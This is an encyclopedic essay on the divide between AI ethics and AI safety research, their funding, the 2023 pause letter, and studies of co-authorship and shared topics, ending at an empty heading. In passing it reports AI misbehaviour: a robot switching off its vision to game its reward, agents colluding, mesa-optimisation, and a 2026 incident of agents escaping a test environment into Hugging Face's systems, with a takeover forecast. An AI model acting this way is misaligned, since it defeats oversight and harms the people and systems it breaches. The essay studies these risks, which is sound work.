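# AI Ethics, AI Safety and the Charge of Ethics-Washing

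## The two research communities and how their dispute began

AI ethics and AI safety are two research communities that study the harm artificial intelligence can do. The ethics community works mainly on fairness, accountability and social harm from systems already in use. The safety community works mainly on keeping increasingly capable systems under human control, which includes preventing catastrophe. Both include advocates as well as researchers. They formed institutions at about the same time. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) dates the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a safety group at Berkeley, to August 2016 and the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, to November 2017. The tension between the two communities drew wide attention only in the spring of 2023, when two public statements about the dangers of AI, and the replies to them, brought it into the newspapers.

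### AI ethics

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), a well-known paper in AI ethics, tested three commercial programs that classify a person's gender from a photograph. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one standard set of test photographs and 86.2% of another, so a program could score well on either while doing badly on darker faces. Buolamwini and Gebru assembled a new set with a balance of genders and skin types and compared the programs' errors group by group. The programs misclassified darker-skinned women most often, with error rates of up to 34.7%. The highest error rate for lighter-skinned men was 0.8%, a difference that a single accuracy figure for each product would have hidden.

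Errors like these are present harms, meaning injuries and injustices that AI systems, or the work of building them, already cause to identifiable people or groups. Some are much worse than a wrong label. The Boston Globe reported in 2023 that Randal Quran Reid of Atlanta spent nearly a week in jail after a facial recognition system wrongly identified him as a purse thief in a state he had never visited.

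Researchers in this community take a sociotechnical approach, studying a system as the technology together with the people and institutions around it. Roytburg and Miller (2026), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the approach to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science, and note that its remedies go beyond technical fixes to include regulation and giving affected people a part in design. The community also places great importance on accountability, an obligation to answer to an outside body that can judge conduct and impose consequences. For example, a bank is accountable if a regulator can inspect its credit-scoring program and fine it for discrimination, but not if it only reports on its own values.

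Two conferences publish much of this research. The ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) brings together computer scientists, lawyers and social scientists. It first met in New York in February 2018, and *Gender Shades* appeared in the proceedings of that meeting. The AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) held its seventh meeting in 2024.

Technology companies and charitable foundations help pay for FAccT. An older copy of Wikipedia's *ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency* lists DeepMind, Facebook, Google and the Rockefeller and MacArthur foundations among the sponsors. The MacArthur Foundation lists a grant of $10,000 for the 2022 meeting. Under FAccT's *Sponsorship Policy*, a sponsor can buy a package for between $10,000 and $75,000 but has no say over which papers the conference accepts and cannot choose how organisers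 spend the money. Some members remain uneasy about the arrangement, and Young, Katell and Krafft (2022) brought a paper on "corporate entanglement at FAccT" to the conference. Less is public about AIES, and FAccT's *Sponsorship policy review* (2023) found no sponsorship policy there. Sponsorship mostly covers travel and registration, so it reveals little about who pays for the research.

### AI safety

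The fear behind AI safety is older than the field. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that the "dominance of the machine" would come nearer as machines grew more efficient. In the early 2000s the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom made that fear a subject of study, and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought it to a wide readership. In Roytburg and Miller's summary, Bostrom argues that a machine far more intelligent than people could have extremely good or extremely bad effects, and that because these outcomes differ so much, researchers have to work on its goals before anyone builds it.

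Bostrom's best-known illustration, from a 2003 paper, is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. If it were powerful enough, it would turn everything within reach into paperclips, including people, without any malice towards them. Such a machine would pose an existential risk, which is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

Discussions of such risk usually involve artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that could compete with the best humans at almost any task. One AGI might both design a bridge and argue a legal appeal. A program that plays chess better than any person does not qualify, because it can do nothing else.

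*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), written by researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, strongly influenced the technical side of the field. It is about accidents, meaning cases where a designer has a task in mind but the system built for it produces harmful, unexpected results. It uses a fictional office-cleaning robot to illustrate five problems.

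- **Side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room, and its objective covers only the mess.
- **Reward hacking.** The robot earns reward when it sees no mess, so it switches off its own vision.
- **Scalable oversight.** It should throw away sweet wrappers and keep stray phones. It could ask the owners, but only now and then, so it has to learn the right behaviour from few answers.
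- **Safe exploration.** It should try out new ways of mopping without ever putting a wet mop into an electrical socket.
- **Distributional shift.** Habits that it learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

None of this requires a superintelligent machine, and Amodei and colleagues thought that extreme scenarios could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions". They were also sympathetic to the concerns of AI ethics. In this paper, one of the field's founding technical works, they listed privacy and fairness as neighbouring problems and expected fruitful contact with the people working on them. The paper also had a link to the existential-risk side, since one of its authors had a grant from the Future of Life Institute, which later organised the 2023 pause letter.

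Safety researchers publish differently from their colleagues in ethics. As of 2021 they had no independent conference and met in workshops at the large machine-learning conferences, according to *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021). A few specialised meetings have appeared since, but much of the work goes straight onto the preprint server arXiv or two web forums, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* attributes this partly to researchers who expect human-level AI within a few years and do not want to wait months for peer review. As a result, outsiders scrutinise the work less. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied the community's forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, and concluded that its moral convictions and its claims to knowledge reinforce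 each other.

Much of the money for AI safety research comes from donors with ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that looks for ways to do the most good and began largely with causes such as malaria nets. Many effective altruists also hold to longtermism, the view that present decisions should give heavy weight to people who may live in the far future. Longtermists consider even a small chance of human extinction enormously important because extinction would prevent all later generations from existing. Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly named Open Philanthropy, has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024, by Transformer's count. (Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder.) Ahmed and colleagues describe another large contribution in 2022 from the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, whose fund dissolved when his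 exchange went bankrupt. AI companies now do a growing share of safety research themselves, and the grant-makers listed in *Math for AI safety* (2026) include a government body, the UK's AI Security Institute.

### What people mean by "safety" and "alignment"

The word "safety" has no settled meaning in these debates. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) confines the field to long-term risks from AGI. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider a far broader definition that counts any project meant to prevent or reduce harm from AI as safety work. This definition would include *Gender Shades*. Although it is simple and appealing, they find that it fits poorly with how safety researchers and organisations talk about their field.

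Published research on AI safety looks broader than the talk about it suggests. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two large indexes of academic papers, added influential preprints by following citations, and kept 383 papers that were motivated by a need for safe AI. They sorted the papers by the kind of risk each addressed. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data that makes a system unreliable, a familiar engineering problem. The smallest covered undesirable behaviour, including whether an intelligent agent would accept correction. The review left out web forums and most preprints, where much of the work on existential risk appears, and the two reviewers partly concede that this skews the result. Their review is good evidence that "safety" covers a great deal besides extinction, but it is a poor measure of how much attention extinction gets.

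"Alignment" is just as ambiguous. In the usual safety sense it means getting an AI system to act in accordance with human values and intentions, and the robot that blinds itself to avoid seeing dirt is a failure of alignment. Ethics researchers ask whose values those are. Roytburg and Miller describe the first concern as a problem of control and the second as a problem of justice. If an employer wants a hiring program to favour applicants who resemble past recruits, and it does, the program is aligned in the first sense. But an applicant it rejects because few people like her have worked there has good reason to call it unjust, and so misaligned in the second sense.

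### The letter, the reply and the statement

In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn helped to found, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released earlier that month, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and governments were to impose one if the laboratories could not arrange it quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, enforced by outside auditors. The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, watermarks on synthetic media, legal liability for harm and public money for safety research. It eventually gathered more than 31,000 signatures.

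The letter's first footnote, supporting the claim that AI poses "profound risks to society and humanity", cited *Superintelligence* alongside "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper critical of large language models that had appeared at FAccT in 2021. The linguists Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major and the computer scientists Margaret Mitchell and Timnit Gebru, who wrote the paper, objected at once. Gebru's departure from Google in 2020 had followed a dispute over it. In a joint reply published on 31 March by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023), the four accepted some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarking, and agreed that unelected technology leaders should not make decisions about AI, but they rejected almost everything else in the letter.

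Their main complaint was that the letter drew attention to imaginary "powerful digital minds" and away from what companies were already doing: exploiting workers, taking data on a massive scale, filling the world with synthetic media and concentrating power. They blamed longtermism, which they called a dangerous ideology. They also argued that such language exaggerates what the systems can do and makes the machines seem responsible instead of their builders. Instead of a pause, they wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs, and holding builders accountable for what their products put out. They also wanted the people most affected, such as gig workers, migrants and artists, to have a say.

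The reply overstated its case when it claimed that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms. The letter raised the flood of machine-made propaganda in its second paragraph and asked for liability rules, though it did not mention exploited labour or data taken without consent. Mitchell also told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4 and that the letter's story benefited the institute's supporters. Elon Musk's foundation was the institute's largest listed donor in 2021, with about €3.5 million, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*.

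The institute answered in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), also dated 31 March. Its staff proposed the computation used in a training run as a workable measure of a system's power. They called discrimination, misinformation and the concentration of economic power "deeply concerning", pointed to their support for the EU's AI Act, and said that work on present dangers and work on future ones were not "mutually exclusive".

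Two months later, on 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which declared that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It did not call for a pause, a law or a regulator. The Center wanted to show how many experts took the gravest risks seriously. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists in the world, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, companies whose training runs the March letter had sought to halt.

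Those executives' names raised suspicion. The same day, the Los Angeles Times, in *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023), asked in its headline whether the warning was a marketing ploy. A day later, several researchers objected in VentureBeat. Sara Hooker, then head of the research non-profit Cohere for AI, said that existential risk had been a "fringe topic" at a major machine-learning conference that month, despite the headlines. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech argued that people may be able to worry about any number of dangers, but research money and attention are limited, so one danger can crowd out another. Yacine Jernite, of the AI company Hugging Face, feared regulatory capture, in which a regulated industry shapes the rules to serve its own interests, because talk of extinction lets companies present themselves as the people who should write the rules.

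The Center had tried to forestall the complaint about neglect by saying in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that it was crucial to address the harm AI was already doing. Two of its research fellows, Harding and Kirk-Giannini, still thought the warning needed balancing. In The Boston Globe, they criticised Hinton for saying on television that Gebru's concerns were less "existentially serious" than a takeover by machines. They also attributed both kinds of danger to companies' incentive to put their own interests before everyone else's.

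By late 2026, people inside the AI companies were warning of catastrophe. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* recounts that in September a researcher resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", and Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development. By then, AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had broken into real organisations, including Hugging Face.

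The persistent picture of two hostile camps may be wrong. In *Views on AI Aren't Binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) describe "two overlapping communities" with a good deal of goodwill between them. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who argued against equating safety with existential risk, had signed the extinction statement. Evidence can help to show whether the communities overlap in their members, problems and political aims. Bristow and colleagues add that companies can exploit stories about uncontrollable AI for financial gain whether or not the stories are true. Companies can use ethics in the same way, and DeepMind had ties to both communities, since its chief executive signed the extinction statement and the company had sponsored FAccT. The remaining question is whether companies use the language of either community to avoid outside constraint.

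## How far the two communities share authors and research problems

Two research communities can share members without sharing research problems, or the reverse. A statistician might write about racial bias with one set of colleagues and about reward hacking with another, and so belong to both communities without connecting their problems. A lawyer who studies unexplained loan refusals and an engineer who studies the inner workings of language models both want to know why a program produced a particular answer, though they may never meet. In recent studies, Roytburg and Miller measured who writes papers with whom, while Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared what the papers are about.

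### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller released their study in December 2025 and published it in July 2026, in the proceedings of a conference intended to bring safety and ethics researchers together. They began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences, from 2020 to 2025. Four of the conferences cover AI and machine learning in general, five cover natural language processing (the computer processing of text and speech), and the other three are FAccT, AIES and a smaller conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning.

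To find the relevant papers, Roytburg and Miller drew up a list of 114 terms typical of safety research, such as "reward hacking" and "loss of control", and another of 102 terms typical of ethics research, such as "algorithmic bias" and "labor rights". A paper that matched at least one term went through to a second round. When they tested the lists on 225 papers they had already sorted by hand, the terms caught 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but the false-positive rates were 41% for safety and 56% for ethics. They therefore had a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, screen the remaining 11,831 papers and keep only those whose main topic was AI safety or AI ethics, which left 6,442. Two people checked 120 of the model's decisions. One agreed with 109 and the other with 113, so the selection looks fairly reliable.

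The labels are less reliable. Roytburg and Miller scored each paper by the fraction of its safety and ethics terms that were safety terms. A paper scoring 1 counted as pure safety, one scoring 0 as pure ethics, and anything in between as mixed. This gave 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and only 609 mixed ones. But the safety list includes ordinary words such as "testing", "validation" and "explainability". A paper about testing a facial recognition program for gender bias would count as mixed because of the word "testing". A paper about explaining credit decisions to rejected applicants could count as pure safety if "explainability" were its only match, although many people in AI ethics would consider it part of their field.

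Roytburg and Miller scored each author in the same way, using all of the author's papers. Most of the 20,690 authors had only one paper in the collection, and the network leaves them out because they had too few connections to analyse. Of the 4,564 authors with two or more papers, 27% were pure safety, 22% were pure ethics and 51% were mixed.

The fact that 51% of regular authors are mixed doesn't rule out a divide, because the label is too generous. Someone with ten safety papers and a single stray ethics term counts as mixed, and the more a person publishes, the more likely a stray term becomes. Among authors with one paper, only about 9% are mixed. If nobody specialised, and authors drew two papers each at random from the collection, about 59% would be mixed, and the share would be higher for authors who drew three or four. The real figure of 51% therefore points to some specialisation,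 though hardly to two closed populations.

#### The 83% figure and its baseline

In the best-known result, Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of pairs of authors who had written at least one paper together belonged to the same community. They called this share, known as homophily, "the starkest evidence of the schism".

A figure like this means little without a baseline. If a network has two groups of equal size and people choose co-authors without regard to group, half of all links will join members of the same group by chance (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5). If one group instead makes up 90% of the network, that share rises to 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so a homophily of 83% would be no evidence of a divide.

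The AI network resembles the first case. Of the links that involve a safety author, 73.5% lead to another safety author, and the equivalent figure for ethics is 68.2%. Both are lower than the overall 83.1% because a link across the divide counts against both groups but only once in the total. The three percentages fit together if, out of every 1,000 links, about 469 join two safety authors, 362 join two ethics authors and 169 cross the divide. The two sides would then be nearly equal in size, and random linking would give a homophily of about 51%, far below the observed 83.1%. Roytburg and Miller reached the same conclusion by shuffling the labels and rewiring the links a thousand times each.

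The same arithmetic leaves no links for mixed authors as a separate group, although they make up half of the network. A pure safety author also cannot have written with a pure ethics author, because their joint paper would count towards both scores and at least one of them would no longer be pure. Each of the 169 crossing links must therefore involve someone with a mixed record. Roytburg and Miller apparently assigned these people to one side or the other, perhaps according to which kind of term they used more, but they do not state the rule. They describe the 83.1% as collaborations between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics", which can hardly be right. It would be more accurate to say that people mostly write with others who lean the same way.

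Even this leaning is partly a result of the collaboration, because a joint paper pushes both co-authors' scores in the same direction. If every author had two papers, one of them joint, and coin tosses decided each paper's subject and settled ties, two co-authors would land on the same side 62.5% of the time, even if nobody preferred like-minded colleagues. Shuffling the labels among authors removes this effect from the baseline, so the true baseline is somewhere above 51%. A fairer test would shuffle the labels among papers and then recalculate each author's score. Since 83.1% is also well above 62.5%, the preference for like-minded co-authors is probably real, but smaller than it looks.

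#### Distances and bridges

Roytburg and Miller also measured the distance between authors, counting co-authors as one step apart and a co-author's co-author as two. They found that 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author are within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% if the safety and ethics labels were shuffled. They concluded that something about the structure of the field impedes collaboration across it.

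The breakdown by group, which Roytburg and Miller give in an appendix, complicates this conclusion.

| Pairs of authors connected within | Safety–safety | Ethics–ethics | Safety–ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 steps | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 steps | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

At five steps, an ethics author is more likely to be connected to a given safety author than to another given ethics author. Much of the low cross-group figure may therefore reflect sparse connections within ethics rather than a divide between the fields. Ethics may be less connected because its researchers write in smaller teams. The collection has about 3.4 pure safety authors per pure safety paper, but only 2.5 pure ethics authors per pure ethics paper. The divide is clearest at short distances, where cross-group pairs are the least likely of the three kinds of pair to be connected.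 By seven steps, the difference between cross-group pairs and the average within-group pair is no longer statistically significant.

The claim that a tiny elite holds the two fields together needs more correction. According to the abstract, 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields, but the underlying figures are about authors, not papers. Roytburg and Miller traced the shortest co-authorship chains between safety and ethics authors and found that the top 5% of authors lay on 88.1% of them. When they randomly shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels, the top 5% still lay on 86.4%. For the top 1%, the share was 58.0% with the real labels and 52.9% with the shuffled ones. Nearly all of the concentration therefore comes from a few researchers having a great many co-authors, and very little comes from the divide between the fields.

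Many chains between the two communities survived when Roytburg and Miller removed the 100 best-connected authors. *Closing the Gap*, by bradleclerc, exaggerated the effect, telling readers that without these people the connectivity between the communities disappears completely. The share of cross-group chains running through the top 1% of authors did fall to zero. But 1% of 4,564 authors is about 46 people, so removing 100 probably removed all of them, and no chain can run through people who are no longer in the network. The share also fell to zero in the shuffled and rewired networks.

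There is better evidence that prolific authors account for a disproportionate share of the links between the two communities. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors, about 9% of the network, homophily rose from 83.1% to 90.7%, meaning that more of the remaining collaborations were within a single community. This evidence still calls for some caution, because an author with many papers is more likely to have used terms from both lists.

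About a third of the study's 6,442 papers come from natural language processing conferences, and only about a fifth come from FAccT and AIES. The study counts someone who checks a chatbot for gender stereotypes as an ethics author and someone who studies jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's restrictions) as a safety author. Neither necessarily has any connection to the people who argued over the pause letter in 2023. The collection also leaves out preprints, where much safety research appears, and journals, where many lawyers and philosophers publish. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge these gaps and point out that co-authorship does not capture influence, since researchers can use each other's work without writing together.

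### What the papers are about

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish four ways in which the communities can deal with each other and favour the one that builds on shared problems. To identify those problems, they assembled 3,550 papers. For ethics, they took all 1,770 papers that AIES and FAccT had published since both conferences began in 2018. Safety research has no equivalent conference, so they took the 383 papers from their earlier review, *AI Safety for Everyone*, and added 1,397 from individual researchers and 35 laboratories and institutes, including Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute. The resulting 1,780 safety papers have a cut-off date of 9 July 2025.

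They first ran the titles and abstracts through programs that group words and topics, and used the results to draw up two lists of risks. The ethics list had 60 entries, including bias in automated decisions and the mistreatment of crowdworkers, who label data for small payments. The safety list had 56, including jailbreaks and sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. One of the two then read every title and abstract twice, assigning each paper up to three risks each time, first from the list for the paper's own field and then from both lists together. The second round exposed the overlap, because papers in either field could now be assigned risks from the other field's list.

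#### Risks on one side only

Ethics papers deal overwhelmingly with discrimination, toxic content and exclusion, while safety papers deal most often with poor design and evaluation, such as a program fitted so closely to one set of data that it fails on another. Ethics papers are almost alone in discussing software that manages workers, the unequal effects of AI on the environment, data that companies collect without consent, and automated decisions that people cannot contest. They also study the difference between whether a system is fair and whether people think it is.

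Risks found almost entirely in the safety papers include AI agents that collude with one another, systems that repeatedly improve themselves, and interference with the reward signal a system learns from. Another is mesa-optimisation, in which training produces a system that pursues its own goal, which may differ from the one its designers intended. Safety researchers also worry that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

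Most of the ethics risks concern what an employer, a company or a public body does to people with an AI system, while most of the safety risks concern what the system itself does. The methods reflect this difference. Ethics researchers often involve the people affected by a system in its design, which safety researchers almost never do. Safety researchers read a model's written reasoning to catch misbehaviour, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found no such work in the ethics papers.

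#### Seven shared risks

They singled out seven risks that both fields study, though usually with different questions in mind.

| Shared risk | What ethics researchers tend to ask | What safety researchers tend to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that nobody can interpret | Can the person affected understand the explanation and act on it? | Can researchers understand the model well enough to monitor and control it? |
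| Poorly specified requirements | Do people and systems misunderstand each other, and do new biases emerge in use? | Do designers know enough about the system to say what it should do? |
| Unreliable benchmarks | Do the tests measure fairness? | Do the tests reveal weak performance, misuse or loss of control? |
| Weak governance | Who is liable when something goes wrong? | Is the system technically reliable from development to use? |
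| Undisclosed training data | Where did the data come from, and is any of it illegal or abusive? | How do the data affect what the model can do and what it memorises? |
| Changing data | Does the system remain fair? | Does the system still work? |
| Malicious use | Can people use it for impersonation or give it unethical commands? | Can people jailbreak it or poison its training data? |

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh chose the seven risks from either field's list that appeared most often in the other field's papers. They would have had a top seven even if very few papers had addressed the other field's risks, so the number seven does not measure how much the fields overlap.

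The two communities' work also overlaps more on some shared risks than on others. The overlap is close when the problem is changing data. If a hospital buys a program that predicts which patients will need intensive care, and the program was trained on records from another city, a safety researcher would want to know how much less accurate it is in the new hospital. An ethics researcher would want to know whether accuracy falls further for some groups of patients than for others. Both need the same records and nearly the same calculation, so they could easily write one paper together. They have less in common on interpretability. An applicant who has been refused a loan needs to know what to change before applying again. A researcher who traces the circuits inside a language model, the groups of internal components that jointly carry out some task, may learn a great deal about the model without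 producing anything that would help the applicant.

The remedies that researchers propose are similarly mixed. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh considered the overlap most striking in efforts to find out what people value and build it into AI systems. Ethics researchers work on ways to draw out a diverse range of values, while safety researchers often infer preferences from what people do, or train a model on people's ratings of its answers. Both fields also use some of the same tools to explain a system's output, such as maps that highlight the parts of an image that influenced a classification. Ethics researchers tend to want these explanations so that someone can be held accountable after a failure, whereas safety researchers tend to want them to prevent the failure.

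#### Are the fields converging?

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also measured whether the two literatures are becoming more alike. They used a program that converts each title and abstract into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings, and compared the two fields year by year. The fields have become more similar over time, mostly because safety papers moved closer to the average ethics paper. Ethics papers did not move as much toward the average safety paper.

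This could mean that safety researchers are taking up the concerns of ethics researchers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest another explanation, that researchers' prose is becoming more uniform because they now write with the help of AI tools. That does not easily explain the one-sided movement, unless safety researchers rely on such tools more heavily. A change in how the papers were collected may matter more. The database search that supplied the 383 older papers ended in November 2023, so the later safety papers come almost entirely from the laboratories and individual researchers. Engineering papers about controlling robots or tolerating noisy data would become rarer after that date, and papers about chatbots, which naturally mention people and society, would take their place. Repeating the comparison with only the laboratory papers would help to settle the matter. Until then, the rising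 similarity is weak evidence that the fields' concerns are converging.

#### How the choice of papers affects the answer

The coding has weaknesses too. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh shuffled the order of the papers and the risks to reduce bias, but only one person assigned the risks, so there was no second opinion to compare. That person also worked from titles and abstracts, which may leave out a secondary concern that the paper discusses for several pages.

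A bigger problem is that they assigned papers to ethics or safety by where each paper came from. A 2018 paper on discouraging greedy behaviour in reinforcement-learning agents, programs that learn by trial and error, counts as ethics because AIES published it, although it would fit well with the cleaning-robot examples in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The safety papers include "Consistency Models", which is about a faster way of generating images and came from researchers at OpenAI. Some of the apparent overlap in problems may therefore come from safety researchers publishing at an ethics conference, which is a real overlap, but in people and venues.

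The results of such reviews depend heavily on which papers they include, as an earlier review by Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh shows. They searched for papers that combined a term for AI with a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and kept about one in seven of the 2,783 papers they found through this search and by following citations. They argued that this literature continues the older tradition of safety engineering in fields such as aviation and medicine, and that treating existential risk as the defining concern of AI safety could drive away researchers who do not share that concern. In a map of terms that appeared together in the papers, the largest cluster concerned people, health and society, and included trust and accountability.

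The search terms help explain why noisy or unusual data came first among the risks in that review, since "robust" is the standard word in statistics for a method that tolerates bad data. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh added papers from laboratories and individual researchers for the later study, poor design and evaluation came first, even though the 383 older papers still made up more than a fifth of the collection. The larger collection also includes topics such as weapons development and political destabilisation. How close safety research seems to AI ethics therefore depends on whether one looks in engineering journals or on the websites of AI laboratories.

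### Shared problems and separate teams

Roytburg and Miller argue that the gap between the fields persists "despite significant thematic overlap", and that the barriers must therefore be more social and institutional than intellectual. They point to separate conferences, departments and sources of funding. Their network shows the gap, but it cannot measure how much the themes overlap, because its labels depend on sorting them into two lists. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that interpretability was one of the most prominent problems in both fields, while Roytburg and Miller put the word on the safety list. An ethics researcher who works on a shared problem such as interpretability can therefore appear in the network as mixed, or even as a safety researcher.

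The comparison of risks only partly supports the institutional explanation. The explanation is plausible for a problem such as changing data, where the two kinds of researcher could use the same records but seldom meet because they attend different conferences. It is less so where their problems have little in common beyond a shared heading. An expert on consumer credit law and an expert on the circuits of language models are unlikely to write papers together, and a joint conference would not necessarily change that.

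The two studies establish that authors at the large conferences prefer to write with colleagues who lean the same way, though nobody has properly measured how strongly, and that many of them have published work that touches both fields. A good test would be whether researchers on a narrow problem that both fields study write with people from the other field less often than their numbers would predict, but neither study did this. The problems overlap most in testing, data and explanation, and least where ethics researchers study the power of employers and safety researchers study self-improving machines. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas's phrase "two overlapping communities" fits these findings better than the view that the two are completely separate, although neither a co-authored paper nor a shared topic shows whether the people involved want the same things done about AI.

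## What the communities disagree about and where they act together

People in AI ethics and AI safety can study the same problem and still disagree about what counts as evidence of a risk, whose harm comes first, whether the remedy is technical or political, and whether anyone should build the most powerful systems. People who agree on one of these questions often disagree on another, so they do not divide neatly into two camps.

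### What counts as evidence of a risk

The strongest evidence in AI ethics is documented harm. In Randal Quran Reid's case, a lawyer could ask which program had produced the false match, who had relied on it and how the mistake had harmed him. Nobody can document human extinction in this way, so safety researchers have to argue from forecasts. They look at how fast AI systems are improving and how those systems misbehave in tests, then reason about what a more capable system with the same faults might do.

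Bristow and colleagues list each community's complaints about the other. Ethics researchers object that safety researchers put probabilities on catastrophes without evidence and do not explain how AI would cause one. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) develop the point about probabilities in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch. They argue that a probability for the invention of human-level AI is only somebody's opinion, because nobody can repeat the invention the way one can toss a coin many times to estimate its chance of landing heads.

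In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The survey is good evidence that the worry is common among experts outside the companies, but much weaker evidence that 10% is the right number.

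Safety researchers can reply that governments often have to act without data on how often a harm occurs. A minister who refuses to estimate a risk and then does nothing has treated it as small. According to Bristow and colleagues, safety researchers also complain that critics dismiss their arguments with insults and dismiss language models as "spicy autocorrect". An opinion can be a reasonable basis for a decision that cannot wait, but averaging many opinions does not produce a measurement, especially if the people who hold them have all read the same arguments.

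AlgorithmWatch relies on forecasts too. Loi and colleagues describe a path from human rights violations to weaker democracy, then to failures of cooperation, and then to a society that cannot deal with threats to its existence. They consider this path about as plausible as a catastrophe caused by a misaligned machine. They also suspect that people are biased against such complicated risks, but admit that this needs empirical research. The path may be real, but nobody has measured how likely it is either.

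In 2026, part of the case for AI safety began to rest on a recorded incident rather than a forecast. That July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and the first author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, discussed the incident that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He acknowledged that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could take over the whole internet by hijacking computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The takeover is still a forecast, but it is now based partly on an incident that investigators can check.

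### Whose harm comes first

According to Bristow and colleagues, safety research mainly expresses utilitarian values, which aim at the greatest total benefit and count future people as well as present ones. Ethics research gives more weight to equality and to the people who already carry the heaviest burdens. The difference matters most in longtermist calculations. TRT World's *Utopian and dystopian scenarios of AI do not lead to concrete regulations* quotes Bostrom's claim that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least ten billion human lives. A millionth of a percentage point is one part in 100 million, so the claim assumes at least a billion billion (10¹⁸) future lives.

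If the harm of extinction is multiplied by the trillions of people who might exist, no present harm can be as large. Loi and colleagues object that such calculations only look neutral. Almost everyone agrees that extinction would be terrible, and possible future people are easy to count, but dignity and justice can't be measured in units, so they are left out. On a view based on rights, jailing an innocent man for a week is a wrong that benefits to other people cannot simply cancel.

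The case for AI safety can rest on people alive today, without counting trillions of future people. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade above 10%, according to The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown*. With about eight billion people alive, a 10% chance amounts to 800 million expected deaths, while a chance of one in ten million amounts to 800. Someone who cares only about people alive today would consider AI safety an emergency on the first estimate and a minor cause on the second. Much of the apparent dispute about values is therefore a dispute about probability. Bristow and colleagues suggest that the root disagreement may be over how likely uncontrollable AI is. Safety researchers generally expect such systems to be possible eventually, while ethics researchers tend to think the chance is negligible for the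 foreseeable future.

Some of the dispute would remain even if everyone agreed that the risk was 10%. Suppose a government could halve the risk by secretly monitoring every programmer in the country. Someone who adds up expected deaths would find this easy to justify, while someone who thinks rights limit what a government may do for a good cause would not.

Loi and colleagues conclude that genuine dialogue is impossible while longtermist methods dominate, because those methods will always put extinction first. This conclusion is too strong. Many people who fear an AI catastrophe expect it within their own lifetimes, so their concern does not depend on longtermism. Loi and colleagues themselves accept that future people matter, and object only to the mathematics that lets future people's interests override everyone else's.

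### Technical or political remedies

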